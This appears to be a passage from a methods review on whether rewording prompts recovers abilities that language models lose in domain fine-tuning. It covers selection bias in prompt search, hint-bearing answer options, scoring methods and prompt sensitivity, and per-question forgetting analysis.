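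A direct test would compare the questions a specialised model answers correctly when the prompt is reworded with those it answers correctly after brief retraining on unrelated facts. Much more overlap than expected by chance would support the idea that the reworded prompt had revealed stored knowledge. None of these studies made that comparison.

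## What a higher score after rewording does and does not show

When a reworded prompt raises a specialised model's score, there is a good argument that the model had kept the ability all along. Rewording adds no training, so the model's parameters stay the same, and one prompt used for 500 varied questions can't contain 500 answers. If the model now answers most of them correctly in its own words, the knowledge must come from its parameters or from the questions themselves.

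A higher score after rewording shows that the fine-tuned model can answer the questions with the new prompt. Saying that the model "kept" the ability also implies that the starting model had the same ability and that the old prompt failed to bring it out after fine-tuning. The score can rise even if those claims aren't both true.

### Easier tasks and hints

Listing the permitted answers in a prompt lets a model gain marks by guessing and can also make the task easier. A medical model might be unable to name the drug that reverses an opioid overdose but still pick naloxone from a list of four. Such a model has kept some knowledge, but not enough to name the drug unaided.

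The options can even give away the answer. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which language models saw the options without the question and still chose correctly in a considerable number of cases. Anyone who adds options to a prompt could run the same test to see how high the model scores from the options alone.

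A new prompt can also supply knowledge. This is a particular risk when a program writes the prompt after reading the model's mistakes, because the prompt may include the corrections. A single medical fact in the prompt can help with several test questions.

### The best of ten prompts

Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on the same kind of test and reports the highest score. Each score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. With a true accuracy of 60 per cent and 500 questions, the typical size of this error is:

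standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

Suppose the ten prompts are all equally good and their errors are independent. The highest of the ten scores is then, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. The highest score would therefore be about 63.4 per cent, an apparent gain of 3.4 points even though no prompt is better than the original.

In practice, all ten prompts usually face the same 500 questions. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, then:

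apparent gain = 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

The apparent gain is 2.4 points if ρ is 0.5, and 1.7 points if ρ is 0.75.

Testing the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes this bias, because the luck that helped it get chosen doesn't carry over. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is the only reason to keep test data separate here. Usually, separate data also prevents a model from being tested on answers it memorised in training, but choosing a prompt doesn't train the model.

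The bias can be large when the test is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Measuring the gain on fresh questions removes the bias but leaves random error, and single estimates from 64 fresh questions were still off by about 6 points.

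Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They compared the best prompt's score with a reference value that gives almost equal weight to every prompt the search kept. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher, depending on the subject and the search method. In one search, Yi-1.5 seemed to improve on mathematics from 19.6 per cent with the default prompt to 21.4 per cent with the best one, but the reference value was 19.3 per cent. These gaps probably overstate the role of luck, because the best prompt may really be better than the average of those kept.

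### General models that gained from a better prompt

Even a real gain on fresh questions may have nothing to do with fine-tuning. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) tested whether general models could tell short medical notes that were correct from those that contained exactly one error. Some notes came from exam questions and others were real hospital notes, with errors that annotators had inserted.

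The researchers started with a standard prompt and improved it with GEPA, a method in which one language model rewrites another's instructions based on the other's mistakes. The search used only exam-style notes, and the final test used separate notes of both kinds. The table shows accuracy before and after the prompt was rewritten.

| Model | Exam-style notes (%) | Hospital notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
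| GPT-5 | 72.0 → 81.6 | 57.6 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2 → 70.0 | 53.4 → 67.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.5 → 67.3 | 55.3 → 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 → 61.5 | 53.7 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 → 64.2 | 53.0 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8 → 52.1 | 52.2 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.1 → 52.1 | 51.8 → 50.0 |

On both sets combined, GPT-5's score rose from 66.9 to 78.5 per cent and Qwen3-32B's from 57.8 to 69.0 per cent. The two smallest models did not improve.

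Much of the gain seems to have come from the models reporting errors less readily. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-32B reported an error in 76.2 per cent of the exam-style notes that were correct. The new prompts included instructions to be conservative and to accept reasonable variations in medical practice. With them, the models raised substantially fewer false alarms but missed slightly more real errors.

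The best prompt for GPT-5 also contained medical facts, such as that infection of the heart's tricuspid valve is most commonly caused by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. A model that then flags a note for naming the wrong bacterium may simply have used the prompt. But the facts probably explain only part of the gain. They came from work on exam-style notes, yet four of the five models that improved gained more on hospital notes, which suggests that the prompt's general advice mattered more.

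If a developer fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on medical data and a prompt like this then raised its score by 11 points, the gain would not be evidence of a recovered ability, because the starting model gained as much. As in the comparisons by Jeong and colleagues, only a gain beyond the starting model's counts as recovery.

The comparison needs the same starting model that was fine-tuned, since a different general model might gain much less from the same prompt. The comparison can also mislead if the starting model already scores near 100 per cent, because it then has little room to improve.

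### Checks on the other explanations

A researcher can test most of the other explanations without changing the model.

| Check | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Give the starting model the same new prompt | The prompt helps models in general |
| Score the old replies leniently | The old replies were already right, but in the wrong form |
| Swap the labels or make them meaningless | The model gives a familiar label without reading the instruction |
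| Use fresh questions | The prompt won by luck |
| Try paraphrases that the search did not use | The gain depends on one exact wording |
| Add unrelated demands like those in IFEval | The model has regained only one answer format |

Lenient scoring is the easiest check because the old replies already exist. If it raises the old score to the level of the new one, the new prompt probably changed only the form of the answers. In that case, the model had kept its knowledge, but the higher score is little evidence that it can follow other instructions. Harmon and colleagues found that when the options were numbers, some models trained to reason about code replied with the number instead of its letter. The measured amount of forgetting therefore depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted answers.

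Even lenient scoring leaves some replies unreadable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its program for reading answers to Korean questions, which cut the share of unreadable replies to below 15 per cent for every model. The remaining unreadable replies contained irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer, so it was reasonable to count them as wrong.

Changing an instruction can show whether the model is using it at all. Shiono and colleagues did this for classification by swapping the labels in film-review tests. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted an instruction instead. Their prompt quoted a reading question that ended with a request to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many out of 100 readers would get the question right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the scoring program compared the probabilities of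 those five numbers.

In 118 of 120 tests, however, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, which would have answered the quoted question. The five numbers together had a median probability of about one in 700 trillion. The program still produced a forecast each time because it used only the numbers' probabilities relative to each other. When the researchers deleted the request for a letter, none of the three Qwen3 models they tested still began with a letter, which confirmed that the models had been following the wrong instruction.

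Paraphrases not used in an automated prompt search are a useful check on the prompts it finds. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that such searches remain brittle, and that small changes in wording cause trouble even when the meaning stays the same. If a gain disappears when "choose the best option" becomes "select the best option", it may still be real for the original wording, but it is poor evidence that the model understands the instruction.

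An exam score cannot show whether instruction-following has recovered more generally, since Apertus-8B's exam answers became slightly easier to parse while its IFEval score fell sharply. Unrelated demands, such as a word limit or a reply in lowercase, can test this. It would be best to add them to the medical questions themselves and to score the medical content separately from the form.

### Which questions the model gets right again

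Even if a new prompt brings a medical model's average score back to the starting model's level, the two models may still answer different questions correctly. Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in programming, with its general starting model. On logic questions, after a correction for guessing, 9.5 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 9.7 per cent went from wrong to right, so an average would have shown almost no change.

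The correction assumes that a model picks at random among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer. The expected share of questions lost by chance alone is then the share it got right by luck before training, multiplied by the share it gets wrong afterwards:

chance loss = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Subtracting this from the observed share gives the corrected forgetting, with zero as the minimum. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent because the model loses 10 per cent of the questions and gains none. The chance loss is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2 per cent, which leaves 8 per cent. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6 per cent for this example, but their formula gives 8.)

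The assumption is a simplification because the models in this study generated text partly at random. A model might therefore get a question right in only half of its attempts. If fine-tuning did not change that, the question would still have a one-in-four chance of counting as lost and the same chance of counting as gained. This randomness may explain some of the losses and gains in the logic results.

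One comparison suggests such noise can be small. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3 per cent of questions and gained 1.4 per cent relative to its starting model, and Harmon and colleagues suspect its training changed it very little. But INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion parameters and gets far more questions right, so a 7-billion-parameter model may vary more. Running the starting model twice would measure the noise directly.

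The same method can show whether a new prompt recovers the correct answers lost in fine-tuning. In an invented example, a starting model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After medical fine-tuning, it loses 20 of these and gains 10 others, for a score of 50. A new prompt then adds ten right answers without losing any, which brings the score back to 60. The prompt has recovered half of the lost answers if all ten are among those 20, and none if the starting model also got all ten wrong. Ten right answers spread at random over the 50 wrong ones would include about four of the lost questions, so the researcher should look for clearly more than four.

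### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Researchers disagree about how strongly wording affects what models can do, and scoring methods explain part of the disagreement. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven general models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompts for each. They scored the open-weight models on the multiple-choice tests in two ways. In one, they took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. In the other, the model wrote an answer and a language model judged whether it matched the correct one.

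Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across prompts with the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Its accuracy averaged about 90 per cent with the judge, and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may come more from how models are evaluated than from a flaw in the models. They asked people to check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 73 per cent of the questions, the model was either right with every prompt or wrong with every prompt. On the difficult science questions in GPQA, the figure was only 52 per cent. Rewording changed whether the answer was right on nearly half of those questions, which is hard to reconcile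 with their view that prompts have minimal impact on correctness. An average score can stay steady even when rewording or fine-tuning changes which questions the model gets right.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern for the two ways of answering. They tested eight open-weight models on 52 tasks with prompts that differed only in features such as punctuation, spacing and option labels. For Gemma 2 9B, the typical standard deviation was 16 points when the model wrote its answer and 1.5 points when the program compared probabilities.

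The studies may not conflict. Hua and colleagues used a judge that could recognise an answer in other words, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match exactly, apart from some tidying of the text. They also put two worked examples in each prompt, which probably made the models more likely to continue with a label and the probabilities therefore more reliable. In both studies, the less stable method could miss an answer that the model would have given in another form.

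Larger models remain somewhat sensitive to prompt format. On ten of the tasks, the gap between the best and worst format averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But on some tasks, even the two larger models had gaps of 8 to 10 points. Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and describe sensitivity to small changes in wording as often extreme. They found that results varied less where average performance was higher. This may be partly because scores close to the maximum have little room to vary.

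*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the wording of a judge model's own prompt can also affect its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models picked the better answer from each pair, using two prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. The sample is tiny, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking an answer against a known solution. For checking against a known solution, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from two different judges.

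None of these studies compared a model's sensitivity before and after domain fine-tuning. If a specialised model keeps answering in its training format, its score could depend more on the scoring method than a general model's score does. To tell whether rewording recovered an ability, researchers should therefore test both the specialised model and its starting model on the original and reworded prompts, and score every reply both strictly and leniently.

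### When none of the prompts works

A few failed prompts also don't show that an ability is gone. An untried prompt might still bring it out, and ten prompts with the same layout may all fail for the same reason.

In the forecasting experiment by Guo and colleagues, the Qwen3 models' forecasts with the original prompt were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those it got wrong. The researchers then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next. The chance that the forecasts correctly ranked a random pair of one right and one wrong answer rose from 49 to 62 per cent. The forecasts were still weak, but the original result had made the models appear to have no such ability.

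Other failures are harder to interpret. The two smallest Qwen3 models stayed near 50 per cent at finding medical errors even after an automated search for better prompts. They may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or the search may have missed a prompt that worked. Even a thorough search can't show that the knowledge is missing, because Zheng and colleagues used retraining to recover facts that their model had failed to give when asked familiar questions.

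The case for a real loss is stronger if the starting model succeeds with the same prompts and the specialised model fails with all of them, including prompts with worked examples and different answer formats. The failed replies should also contain no right answers, even when scored leniently. If brief retraining on unrelated facts doesn't restore the ability, it is probably gone. A hospital choosing a model may not need the retraining test, because an ability that no practical prompt can bring out is of no use to its staff.
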